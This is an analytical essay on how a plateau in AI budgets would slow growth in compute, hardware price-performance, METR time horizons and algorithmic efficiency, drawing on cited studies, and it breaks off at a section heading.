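Using less precise numbers can make computing much faster, but only up to a fixed limit. Computers store each number as a string of binary digits, or bits. Arithmetic on shorter numbers needs smaller circuits and moves less data, so halving the length lets a chip do roughly twice as many operations, which equals about two years of progress at 1.4x a year. AI training has moved from 32 bits to 16 (usually in a format called BF16) and partly to 8 (FP8), and the newest chips also support 4. After 4 bits, only two halvings are possible, to 2 bits and then 1, and models lose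 accuracy when their numbers become too coarse.

If chips could not use even shorter numbers, that alone would not pull the measured trend below 1.4x a year, because the trend largely excludes gains from shorter numbers. Nesov compares all his systems at 16 bits. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's speed by the length of its numbers, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score. Older series, such as the 470 GPUs in Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance*, use 32-bit speeds throughout. Developers have recently gained more than 1.4x a year from hardware because they also used shorter numbers, and they would notice losing that extra gain during a plateau.

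Memory is the weakest part of the trend. Asterisk reported that peak processor speed rose 90,000-fold in 20 years (1.77x a year), while the rate at which ordinary memory delivers data rose 30-fold (1.19x a year). Chipmakers have narrowed the gap with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips beside the processor, but heat limits the height of the stack. Programmers can keep a processor busy while it waits for data by giving it many tasks at once. But *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* (Hennessy, 2026) points out that this only hides the delay and doesn't change the limit on how fast memory can deliver data. Peak speed can therefore rise faster than useful speed.

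Forecasters have also misjudged how much memory limits growth in computing. Asterisk calculated that training compute could grow only threefold by 2030 if memory speed were the limit. By Nesov's estimates, training compute grew about 15-fold between GPT-4 in 2022 and the largest models of 2024.

### Dettmers's case that hardware gains are nearly over

Tim Dettmers, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist known for his work on low-precision numbers, thinks the remaining gains are small. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), he argues that GPUs reached their best performance per dollar around 2018 and have since improved only through one-time additions, such as 16-bit numbers, circuits for multiplying matrices, high-bandwidth memory, and then 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. He believes further changes to number formats would only trade speed against memory. He thinks better ways of moving data within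 racks and data centres would still help, but expects these improvements to run out in 2026 or 2027.

His physical argument is that computation requires moving data as well as doing arithmetic. With smaller transistors, arithmetic takes few resources, but fetching data from a distance still takes many, and memory already takes up most of a chip's area. Engineers could easily build a chip with a far higher peak speed, but memory could not supply data fast enough to make use of it.

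Dettmers also explains why this would hurt AI in particular: each equal step in ability takes several times as much compute as the last. If each step takes ten times as much and compute per dollar grows 1.4x a year, a developer with a flat budget can afford the next step after 6.8 years. If hardware stops improving, that step costs ten times as much money however long the developer waits.

The price data don't support his claim about 2018. Buyers in 2025 got 91% more performance per dollar than buyers in 2024, on Epoch AI's measure, which counts little of the gain from using shorter numbers. But the Blackwell figures support his broader point, since so much of that generation's gain came from packaging and price. Nesov answers that Moore's law, the long-running trend towards more transistors for the same money, was probably always a series of such one-time improvements. People could see that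 the current improvements were running out, but they couldn't see what would replace them.

Dan Fu of the AI company Together AI replied to Dettmers. According to the summary in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu argues that large training runs often achieve only about 20% of their chips' peak speed, and chips that serve customers often achieve less than 10%. He expects the next tenfold gain to come from software that suits the hardware better and from training with 4-bit numbers. He also says today's models were trained on older chips and don't yet reflect what the newest ones can do. When he debated Dettmers in The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), he again argued that better programs could recover a lot of wasted performance.

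The highest rate of use that Asterisk reported for an earlier Nvidia chip was about 60%. Going from 20% to 60% would triple useful computation, and moving from 8-bit to 4-bit training might double it again. The combined sixfold gain would equal 5.3 years of progress at 1.4x a year. Fu gives good reason to doubt that progress will stop in 2027, but these gains happen only once, so they cannot sustain a trend to 2050.

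### Counting chips instead of dollars

Another commenter under *Slowdown After 2028* starts from factories instead of budgets and arrives at a milder slowdown. Training compute in this version is

compute = performance per area × area of chips produced × share used for the run × training time

The commenter estimates that performance per area currently grows 1.35x a year, chip production 1.65x, and the share of the world's chips used by a single run 1.5x. With training time constant, compute grows about 3.3x a year, close to Nesov's 3.55x. Some of this growth is temporary. A single run cannot keep taking a larger share of the world's chips, and production has grown quickly because AI chips used only 5–10% of TSMC's most advanced capacity and could take over more of it. After that, production can grow only as fast as the industry builds factories. The commenter expects production to grow 1.3x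 a year from then on and performance per area 1.2x, for a combined 1.56x. The slowdown would be 2.8-fold instead of 3.7-fold.

If factories make 30% more silicon each year and total spending stays flat, the price per unit area must fall by 23% a year for all of it to sell. Nesov doubts that the price will fall at all, because advanced chips are getting more complicated to manufacture. He also objects that world production is a poor guide to what one company can afford.

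Nesov accepts that budgets would probably keep growing slowly. The largest projects of the dot-com boom cost $19–26 billion in today's money, and 25 years later the largest technology companies could each invest about $80 billion a year, three to four times as much. He applies a similar increase to the $140 billion system he projects for 2028. If the largest companies of 2050 can each invest three times that amount a year, and put two years' investment into a training system, it would cost $840 billion. The second 2,000-fold increase in compute would then come about five years sooner, around 2045.

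That rounds up to budget growth of 1.1x a year, which multiplied by 1.4x gives 1.54x, close to the commenter's 1.56x. More recent spending supports the rounding. Alphabet and Amazon each plan to invest about $210 billion in 2026, eight to eleven times as much as the largest dot-com projects, which implies growth of 8–10% a year since 2000. The commenter's rate is therefore a reasonable estimate if AI budgets grow somewhat faster than the economy, but too high if they stay flat. Nesov also doubts that the growth would be smooth. He expects a painful contraction in the early 2030s, then faster growth from a lower level.

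### What lower profit margins could save

The commenter wondered whether chip profits explained the difference between the two calculations. Nvidia earns a large profit on every chip, and if demand stopped growing, competitors could force it to charge less. Another commenter expects Nvidia's margins to mostly disappear before 2030, which would cut the cost of data centres by 30–60%.

If a system costs 60% less, the same budget buys 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 times as much computation. The time saved is

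log 2.5 / log 1.4 = 2.7 years

Nesov's own figure is 2.8 years out of 22.5. He treats 60% as an upper limit, which he calculates by assuming that profit makes up 90% of the price of an H100 server. In a later reply, he cites a cost of about $50 billion for a one-gigawatt data centre, including $22 billion to Nvidia for GPUs, and estimates Nvidia's margin at only about 25% of the total.

| What happens to prices | Gain in computation per dollar | Time saved at 1.4x a year |
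|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's margin disappears, at 25% of the total cost | 1.33x | 0.9 years |
| GPU prices fall by three quarters | 1.49x | 1.2 years |
| The whole system costs 60% less | 2.5x | 2.7 years |

The effect of falling chip margins also depends on when they fall. If they fall before budgets level off, they speed up the boom and make the later slowdown look sharper. If they fall gradually during the plateau, they support growth in computing per dollar for a while. The commenter who estimated the growth in transistor density forecasts 1.4x a year through 2045, partly by assuming a gradual fall. The forecast combines 1.25x annual growth in performance per area, a decline of about 5% a year in manufacturing costs, and a fourfold gain from margins spread over two decades. Without the gain from margins, the forecast drops to 1.31x a year, and a 2,000-fold rise takes 28 years instead of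 22.6.

### Whether cheaper chips depend on AI spending

One participant in the discussion objected that each improvement in chips takes more research than the last, so steady progress has required steadily rising research budgets. AI now provides much of the growth in chip sales. If AI spending levelled off, research spending could too, and hardware progress might fall to nearly zero.

A simple calculation shows how quickly growth in price-performance could slow. Suppose chip research spending has long grown 20% a year, price-performance has grown 1.4x a year, and price-performance depends only on the total research done so far. That total then equals six years of current spending and also grows 20% a year, so each 20% increase in it raises price-performance 1.4x. If spending now goes flat, the total grows by one year's worth annually, which is a 17% increase in the first year (from six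 to seven) but only 7% in the tenth (from fifteen to sixteen). Price-performance grows 1.33x in the first year, 1.19x in the fifth and 1.13x in the tenth. After 22 years it has risen about 17-fold, compared with about 1,600-fold on the old trend.

The 20% is illustrative, and real research would probably hold up better. Makers of phones and other electronics also pay for better transistors, and an AI industry with flat budgets would still be spending far more than it did when it produced the H100. The calculation still suggests that progress would fade over several years instead of stopping at once.

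The lag between research and products could postpone the fading. New manufacturing methods take many years to reach the market, so much of the research paid for by the present boom has yet to appear in products. Nesov thinks hardware progress might therefore hold up in the 2030s even if spending has levelled off. The commenter who expects margins to disappear also predicts unusually large gains before 2030 from research on AI chips. But so far the data don't show that the boom has sped up hardware progress. Growth of 1.49x a year since 2023 equals the average since 2016, and its confidence interval includes 1.4x.

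A price war would cut Nvidia's margins and make chips cheaper at once, but it could also leave less money for designing the next generation, because Nvidia pays for research out of its profits. A forecast that includes both the full saving from lower margins and an unchanged rate of technical progress is probably too optimistic.

### Memory prices, manufacturers' plans and the years they imply

The recent rise in memory prices, which has already hurt demand for personal computers, works against the decline in computing costs. High-bandwidth memory was already expensive in 2023, when Asterisk put the most advanced kind at $120 per gigabyte, compared with about $3 for ordinary memory. If memory made up a fifth of the cost of an AI system and doubled in price, the system would cost 20% more, which would cancel about half a year of progress at 1.4x per year. Such increases are usually temporary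 because high prices encourage manufacturers to build more capacity.

Manufacturers plan further gains for the next few years. Nvidia releases a major new design about every two years. Its planned Rubin Ultra racks will each draw 600 kilowatts, about as much as 500 American homes, and fit more computation into the same floor space. Chipmakers are moving to the 2nm and 1.4nm manufacturing processes, using more precise lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, which plans another generation of machines after these. Asterisk reported in 2023 that Intel had announced progress on new materials that could make transistors ten times as dense by 2030. These plans make a sudden end to the gains before 2030 unlikely, but we can infer little from them about the two decades that matter most for the slow scenario.

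If AI budgets stayed flat for that long, growth would more likely fall below 1.4x than rise above it. Packaging, lower margins and better software can support the trend into the early 2030s. After that, it would depend increasingly on denser transistors and on research that AI companies no longer fund at a rising rate. The table starts in 2028 and includes a rate of 1.2x to cover slower growth.

| Growth in compute a year | Conditions | Years to a 2,000-fold rise | Date reached |
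|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | Flat budgets, and hardware progress slows | 42 | about 2070 |
| 1.4x | Flat budgets, and the recent hardware trend continues | 23 | about 2050 |
| 1.56x | The hardware trend continues, and budgets grow by about 10% a year | 17 | about 2045 |

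## How far slower compute growth would delay AI capabilities

When compute growth falls from 3.55x to 1.4x a year, a given increase in compute takes 3.8 times as long. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that progress in AI abilities would slow by the same factor. They argue that better algorithms would not reduce the slowdown, because finding them takes compute too. They measure ability by METR's 50% time horizon.

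### A theory that ties time horizons to compute

The theory starts from two equations. The first connects the time horizon to effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the 50% time horizon in minutes and C is training compute in FLOP. A is the multiplier for algorithmic progress, so A × C is effective compute, and F is whatever function turns that into a time horizon. The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

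dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the speed of improvement, and ∝ means "is proportional to". E is experimental compute, the computation researchers use to test ideas. The exponent λ sets how much faster algorithms improve when researchers run more experiments, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find as algorithms get better. Both are positive. Economists use equations of this form to describe research in general.

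Let g with a subscript stand for the yearly growth rate of a quantity, measured in logarithms. Let ε be the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. The growth rates of multiplied quantities add up, so the first equation gives

g_Y = ε × (g_C + g_A)

Dividing the second equation by A shows that g_A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. This ratio holds steady only when its top and bottom grow at the same rate, which requires

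g_A = (λ/β) × g_E

If algorithms improve faster than this, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the number of experiments, and progress slows until the two are back in balance. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that, at recent growth rates, half of any imbalance disappears within months.

They then assume that developers keep dividing their research and development (R&D) compute between training and experiments in the same proportions. Both uses then grow at the same rate g as the total, and

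g_Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × g

Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which this equation allows only if ε was constant. When ε is constant, F is a power law, so every tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. As long as ε stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizons.

The second equation has no term for researchers, human or AI, so adding a million AI researchers would not speed up progress without more chips for experiments. This assumption rules out a software-only takeoff. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this, and say the theory holds only while compute is the main bottleneck or until such a takeoff begins. Forethought's formula for a takeoff instead assumes that progress depends on the number of AI researchers and not on their experiments.

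Accounting for human researchers changes the result only a little. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6x a year. Based on estimates of how much staff and compute each contribute at OpenAI, halving compute growth cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%.

### What two families of models can test

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether ε is constant on two families of openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share nearly the same methods but differ in size, so A stays fixed while C varies. If ε is constant, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line with the same slope for both families.

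They inferred most of the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. For Llama they also ran METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. They fitted one slope to all 30 data points but let each combination of model family and benchmark have its own starting level. The slope explained most of the remaining variation, with an R-squared of 0.906, where 1 is a perfect fit.

The trend flattened for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left the largest with less text per parameter than it could have used. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's compute with the least compute that could have produced an equally good model, which raised the R-squared to 0.949. The slope was 0.454, which means that with unchanged algorithms, ten times as much compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long, and doubling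 the horizon takes 4.6 times as much compute.

They do not consider the result decisive, since it comes from only two families and some flattening remains. A more basic weakness is that the test holds algorithms fixed, so it can support the first equation but provides no evidence about the second, which contains the disputed claim that algorithmic progress follows experimental compute. The historical trends don't settle this either, because two quantities that both grow steadily for six years will look proportional whether or not one drives the other.

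### The forecast under OpenAI's spending plan

To make a forecast, Whitfill and colleagues needed a path for future compute. They took OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending up to 2030, assumed that computation per dollar would keep improving at its old rate, and held growth constant after 2030. On this path compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Time horizons follow by proportion:

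future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

If compute growth slowed, AI systems would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

Harder milestones slip more because more of the journey falls in the slow years. A system's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon, so when compute growth slows, the 80% horizon has more doublings left to go. If the time for one doubling rises from d₁ to d₂, and a milestone is still n doublings away, the delay is

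n × (d₂ − d₁)

A milestone that AI systems reach before the slowdown has no delay at all.

Whitfill and colleagues also fit a version in which the slope declines as compute grows, to reflect the flattening at the top of their data. This concave curve fits slightly better, with an R-squared of 0.972. It raises the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability from two years to seven, because each further doubling of the horizon takes more compute than the last while compute grows more slowly. They conclude that their main forecast understates the delay if returns to compute are diminishing. However, the concave version also implies that growth in time horizons should already have slowed while compute grew at a steady rate, and METR has found that it has sped up since 2024.

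### The delay if only hardware improves

OpenAI's plan is milder than a complete halt in spending growth. Whitfill and colleagues do not calculate the case in which only hardware improves, but their rule makes this easy to do. The table multiplies the doubling time of time horizons by the slowdown in compute growth, starting from 3.55x a year. These figures are illustrative calculations, not published forecasts.

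| Compute growth a year | Conditions | If horizons now double every 7 months | If horizons now double every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.55x | Recent growth continues | 7 months | 4 months |
| 2.2x | Nesov's projection for 2028–2031 | 11 months | 6 months |
| 1.56x | Budgets grow about 10% a year | 20 months | 11 months |
| 1.4x | Flat budgets | 26 months | 15 months |
| 1.2x | Flat budgets, and hardware progress slows | 49 months | 28 months |

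If budgets are flat and compute grows 1.4x, each doubling after the slowdown begins takes 19 months longer on the slower trend and 11 months longer on the faster one. Going from month-long to year-long tasks requires 3.6 doublings, so it would take about eight years instead of two on the slower trend, and four and a half years instead of 14 months on the faster one.

Flat budgets would probably also stop companies from hiring. In the version with human researchers, the slowdown is 2.6-fold if staff keeps growing 1.6x a year, so a seven-month doubling time becomes 19 months. If staff stops growing, the slowdown is 4.4-fold and the doubling time becomes 31 months.

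How capable AI systems become before the plateau also depends on which trend is right. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* extends both trends to a horizon of one month of work, which it defines as 167 hours. AI systems would reach that horizon at 50% reliability by the end of 2027 if horizons double every four months, and by the end of 2029 if they double every seven. A drop in compute growth to 1.4x at the end of 2028 would come after the milestone on the faster trend, but would delay it to late 2032 on the slower one.

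### How fast horizons have grown since 2024

METR (2026) re-estimated the trend in January with a larger set of tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1, and found much faster growth among recent models. The last column shows how fast compute would have had to grow for the theory to hold, assuming that compute growth of 3.55x a year corresponds to the long-run trend.

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged set | Compute growth required |
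|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.55x |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.7x |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17x |

A later chart by Poleg, who tracks METR's results, covers 26 models up to April 2026 and gives almost the same doubling times, 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023.

Training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's data, with no jump to anything like 17x. The computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown more slowly since 2024 than in 2023. So either the measured acceleration is partly an illusion, or something other than compute growth has been lengthening time horizons.

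There is some evidence for an illusion. METR believes its new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. Changing the task set shortened the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and lengthened GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the trend steeper. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, and found another distortion. For AI systems, 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult than two-minute tasks, but difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Lengthening a horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than lengthening it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

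GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of 60 minutes in early 2025, so models passed through the easy stretch in the same years that growth seemed to speed up. But growth stayed fast beyond that stretch. Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 320 minutes, which is 2.4 doublings, or one every 3.7 months. This comparison uses only two models with wide margins of error, but it suggests that the acceleration is at least partly real.

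A change in training methods could explain some of it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the results, as it can for most of METR's tasks. In the theory, a new method that suddenly makes training more productive speeds up the growth of A for a while, but that growth later returns to the rate that experimental compute allows. Several years of rapid growth might therefore not refute the long-run rule.

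### How reliable the newest measurements are

METR estimates a horizon by fitting a curve to an AI system's successes and failures:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula works well when many tasks have lengths near h. But only 31 of the 228 tasks in the enlarged set take people eight hours or more. METR timed people on five of those and estimated the times for the rest.

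In March, METR (2026) examined how much these choices matter, using Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was 11 hours and 59 minutes. Excluding public tasks cut the estimate to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mostly because Opus 4.6 did very well on a handful of them. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the change could only improve its performance. The original failures on easy tasks had flattened the whole curve, which moved its 50% point to longer tasks. Errors in the human times may inflate the newest horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out anything between no effect and a 60% reduction.

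Newer models exceed the range in which the measurements work. Since May 2026, METR has warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon, since an error that lengthens every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation and found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, whereas the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, because it would then have underestimated how long the hardest tasks take. This possibility remains untested.

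METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), presents evidence from public models on tasks related to AI research. According to Newsroom America, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and finds that some abilities are still improving exponentially. The models' judgment lags behind. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

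Horizons are also much shorter in actual work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates from company data that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on research tasks that take people about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations of METR's results give horizons 41 and 33 times as long. Some of the gap arises because METR times people who lack the background knowledge of a company's own staff and may take up to ten times as long.

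A 33-fold gap is five doublings. If time horizons in real work grow at the same rate as METR's, the gap adds five to eight years to the delay under flat budgets, for any milestone that AI systems have not reached when the slowdown begins. Naam finds that real-work horizons are growing more slowly, which would make the delay longer. However, OpenAI's figures show rapid improvement on tasks of particular lengths. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), its agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours has risen from 23% to 46% since March, although researchers may also have changed which tasks they hand over.

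### Progress that outran compute at Anthropic

Evidence from inside Anthropic challenges proportionality more directly, because METR could compare the company's progress with its compute. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal test scores, training data and interviews. thezvi quotes its main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster scaling of training compute did not cause this.

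Naam reports that a five-point gain on Epoch AI's index has corresponded to about one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At the recent frontier rate of 14 points a year, horizons would double every 4.3 months, which agrees well with METR's direct measurements.

The theory could still hold in principle if experimental compute grew faster, since METR's statement concerns training, but the required growth is implausibly fast. With λ/β at 0.95, the value Whitfill and colleagues use for OpenAI, and training compute still growing 3.55x a year, experimental compute would have had to grow about 37x a year to produce a 1.9-fold acceleration. A developer's total R&D compute would have had to grow almost as fast, because experiments already use most of it.

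Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research, though with much uncertainty. Rodriguez adds in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that new data, extra hiring or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. If METR is right, the theory leaves out research done by AI, which has recently become an important input.

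METR cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. Naam thinks much of the gain came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals. He also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the gain. METR had seen internal compute figures, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI speeds up the company's research but said it is "hard to say exactly how much", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

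OpenAI's speedup is much smaller. On its internal version of the index, its models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, 17% faster than Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year for the frontier since late 2024. A difference that small is compatible with ordinary growth in compute.

The later data make exact proportionality unlikely but do not show that compute has stopped mattering. They also change the hardware-only estimate. If compute growth produced the whole four-month trend, flat budgets would stretch the doubling time to 15 months. If compute growth instead accounts only for the older seven-month trend, or 1.7 doublings a year, and new methods and help from AI supply the other 1.3, flat budgets would reduce compute's contribution to about 0.5 doublings a year. Horizons would still double about every seven months, as they did from 2019 to 2025, if the contribution from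 new methods and AI help continued in full. It might not, because AI systems that do research also run on chips and need more of them to test their ideas.

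## Whether better algorithms keep coming when compute growth slows

If researchers keep making algorithms 3x more efficient every year after AI budgets stop growing, a given increase in effective compute takes about 1.65 times as long as before. If algorithmic progress instead depends on compute growth and slows in proportion to it, as in the theory of Whitfill and colleagues, the same increase takes 3.8 times as long.

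### How fast algorithms have improved

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of how fast algorithms have improved. It analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which means efficiency grew roughly 3x a year. Over the whole period, algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient. The estimate covers only pretraining, and its data end before developers began training models to reason at length.

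A later Epoch AI study compared models by their scores on many benchmarks and estimated 6x a year, with results ranging from 2x to 50x across model families. Two other methods in the same study gave 10x and 20x. Anson Ho, who worked on both studies, reviews the estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). He guesses 10x a year for all of training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2x and 50x.

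The estimates vary so much because few developers publish how much compute they use. Comparing individual models can give implausible results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. If the compute needed fell that much every month, it would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year. The 2024 study also assumed that all companies have equally good methods at any given time. According to Anson Ho, the economist Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could make the estimated growth as much as nine times slower.

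### Why catching up is faster than moving ahead

The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a study by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It measures how quickly developers reproduce an ability that somebody else has already reached. For each score on a combined index of benchmarks, the study picks out the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fits a line through these records. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and 57-fold on a weighted average, but the rate for individual lines ranges from 2-fold to 30,000-fold.

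In the comments on the full post, a critic suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, explained the result. Leaving them out lowered the average to 44x but did not change the median, and the critic withdrew the objection. The critic still thought the method exaggerates progress, because developers tune newer models more closely to benchmarks and because reasoning models do more of their computing after training. Even so, the critic expected the compute needed to match one recent DeepSeek model to fall about 13-fold in a year.

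| Estimate | What it measures | Gain a year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3x | 1.5x–64x |
| Later Epoch AI study | Mostly pretraining, judged by benchmarks | 6x | 2x–50x |
| Anson Ho's guess | All of training | 10x | 2x–50x |
| MIRI's study | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16x or 57x | 2x–200x |

The range in the last row is MIRI's forecast for the following year, with a central value of 20x. Whitfill and colleagues' work on time horizons implies about 3.5x.

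Followers have an advantage because they know that an ability is possible and often roughly how the leader achieved it. They can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's abilities and took 3% of the compute, not counting the compute used to train the original. Distillation lets a company reach an existing level of ability with less compute, but it doesn't raise the level that the largest training run can reach.

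Catch-up figures, which measure how fast the compute needed to match an earlier result falls, understate progress in one respect. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years. They point out that this figure leaves out the earlier work that made AlexNet's performance possible. Reaching that performance with much older methods might have taken an astronomical amount of compute, so efficiency may often rise faster before an ability first appears than afterwards.

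A spending plateau would affect followers less than leaders. Followers could keep making existing abilities cheaper for years, because the models they imitate already exist. Leaders' advances would depend on algorithmic progress at the frontier, which nobody can measure directly because that would require knowing how well old methods would have performed with today's compute. Applying MIRI's 16x or 57x figures to the frontier would greatly understate the plateau's effect.

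### Gains that grow with scale

The usual estimates assume that a better algorithm saves the same share of compute on a small training run as on a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small language models with and without individual improvements, such as newer ways to represent the position of words or adjust the model's parameters. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together they made a modern model 7.9 times as efficient as an older design, much less than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

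These savings are far too small to explain a 22,000-fold gain. Most of the rest, they argue, comes from two changes whose benefits grow with scale. One was the switch from LSTMs, the standard language models before 2017, to transformers. The other was the discovery that developers had been making models too large for the amount of training text, a mistake that became more wasteful as training runs grew.

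A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. Above a floor that no model can get below, loss falls as a power of compute:

excess loss = a × C^(−α)

A method with a larger α improves faster as compute grows. Let f be the factor by which the new method reduces the compute needed to match the old one. Setting their losses equal gives

f ∝ C^(1 − α_old/α_new)

If the two exponents are equal, f stays constant. If the new method has the larger exponent, f rises as compute increases, even without further inventions.

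In the experiments, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the larger runs of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 352-fold gain to the transformer and a further 3.7-fold gain to a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Together, all the improvements they consider give a 3,360-fold gain, or 2.1-fold a year, and these two account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. A developer who had stayed at 10¹⁶ FLOP would have gained only about 20-fold from better algorithms in a decade, less than hardware improved over the same period.

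Their figures also show how progress could fade if compute stopped growing. Historically, a modern model's efficiency relative to an LSTM rose 63% a year as compute grew 4.1x a year. That implies a gain of about 2.2x for every tenfold increase in compute. If compute grew only 1.4x a year, the same advantage would rise 12% a year, and if compute stopped growing, it would not rise at all. Relative to an ordinary transformer, the same modern models show a constant twofold gain, even as compute grows. A forecaster who extends the 3x trend through a plateau in compute may therefore be counting gains that came from larger training runs.

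However, the transformers in the experiments had at most 29 million parameters, and Anson Ho notes that the study extrapolates its results across about five orders of magnitude of compute. The older LSTMs might also do better with more careful tuning. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had looked for changing exponents in their historical data and judged the effect negligible. Their data covered much larger models, but those models differed in many ways at once, so a direct experiment is better evidence that the effect exists. The size of the effect at the frontier remains uncertain.

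### What researchers would do with flat compute

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe an extreme case in which better algorithms need more compute to be of any use:

ability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the available algorithms and T is training compute. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles ability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further, to 1,000, adds nothing until the developer has more compute.

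But researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because their employers were planning ever larger runs. They had little reason to look for methods that needed more compute than they would ever have, and no way to test them. If compute stopped growing, researchers would look for ways to get more from runs of the same size, as university laboratories already do.

The record of small-scale research suggests that such work would help when compute growth slows, but not enough to restore the old pace. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, using at most 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. With compute fixed, efficiency improved 1.57x a year. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach found a similar 1.6x a year with data and model size fixed. The two studies hold different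 things constant, so their agreement is partly luck.

If algorithmic progress continued at 1.6x a year, effective compute would grow 2.24x a year under flat budgets (1.4 × 1.6). A given increase would take 2.9 times as long as at the boom rate of 10.7x a year (3.55 × 3). Algorithmic progress could be faster than 1.6x, because most of the industry's effort during the boom went into larger models. It could also be slower, because even small-scale research benefited from a growing supply of chips.

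### Better data and the dispute over compounding

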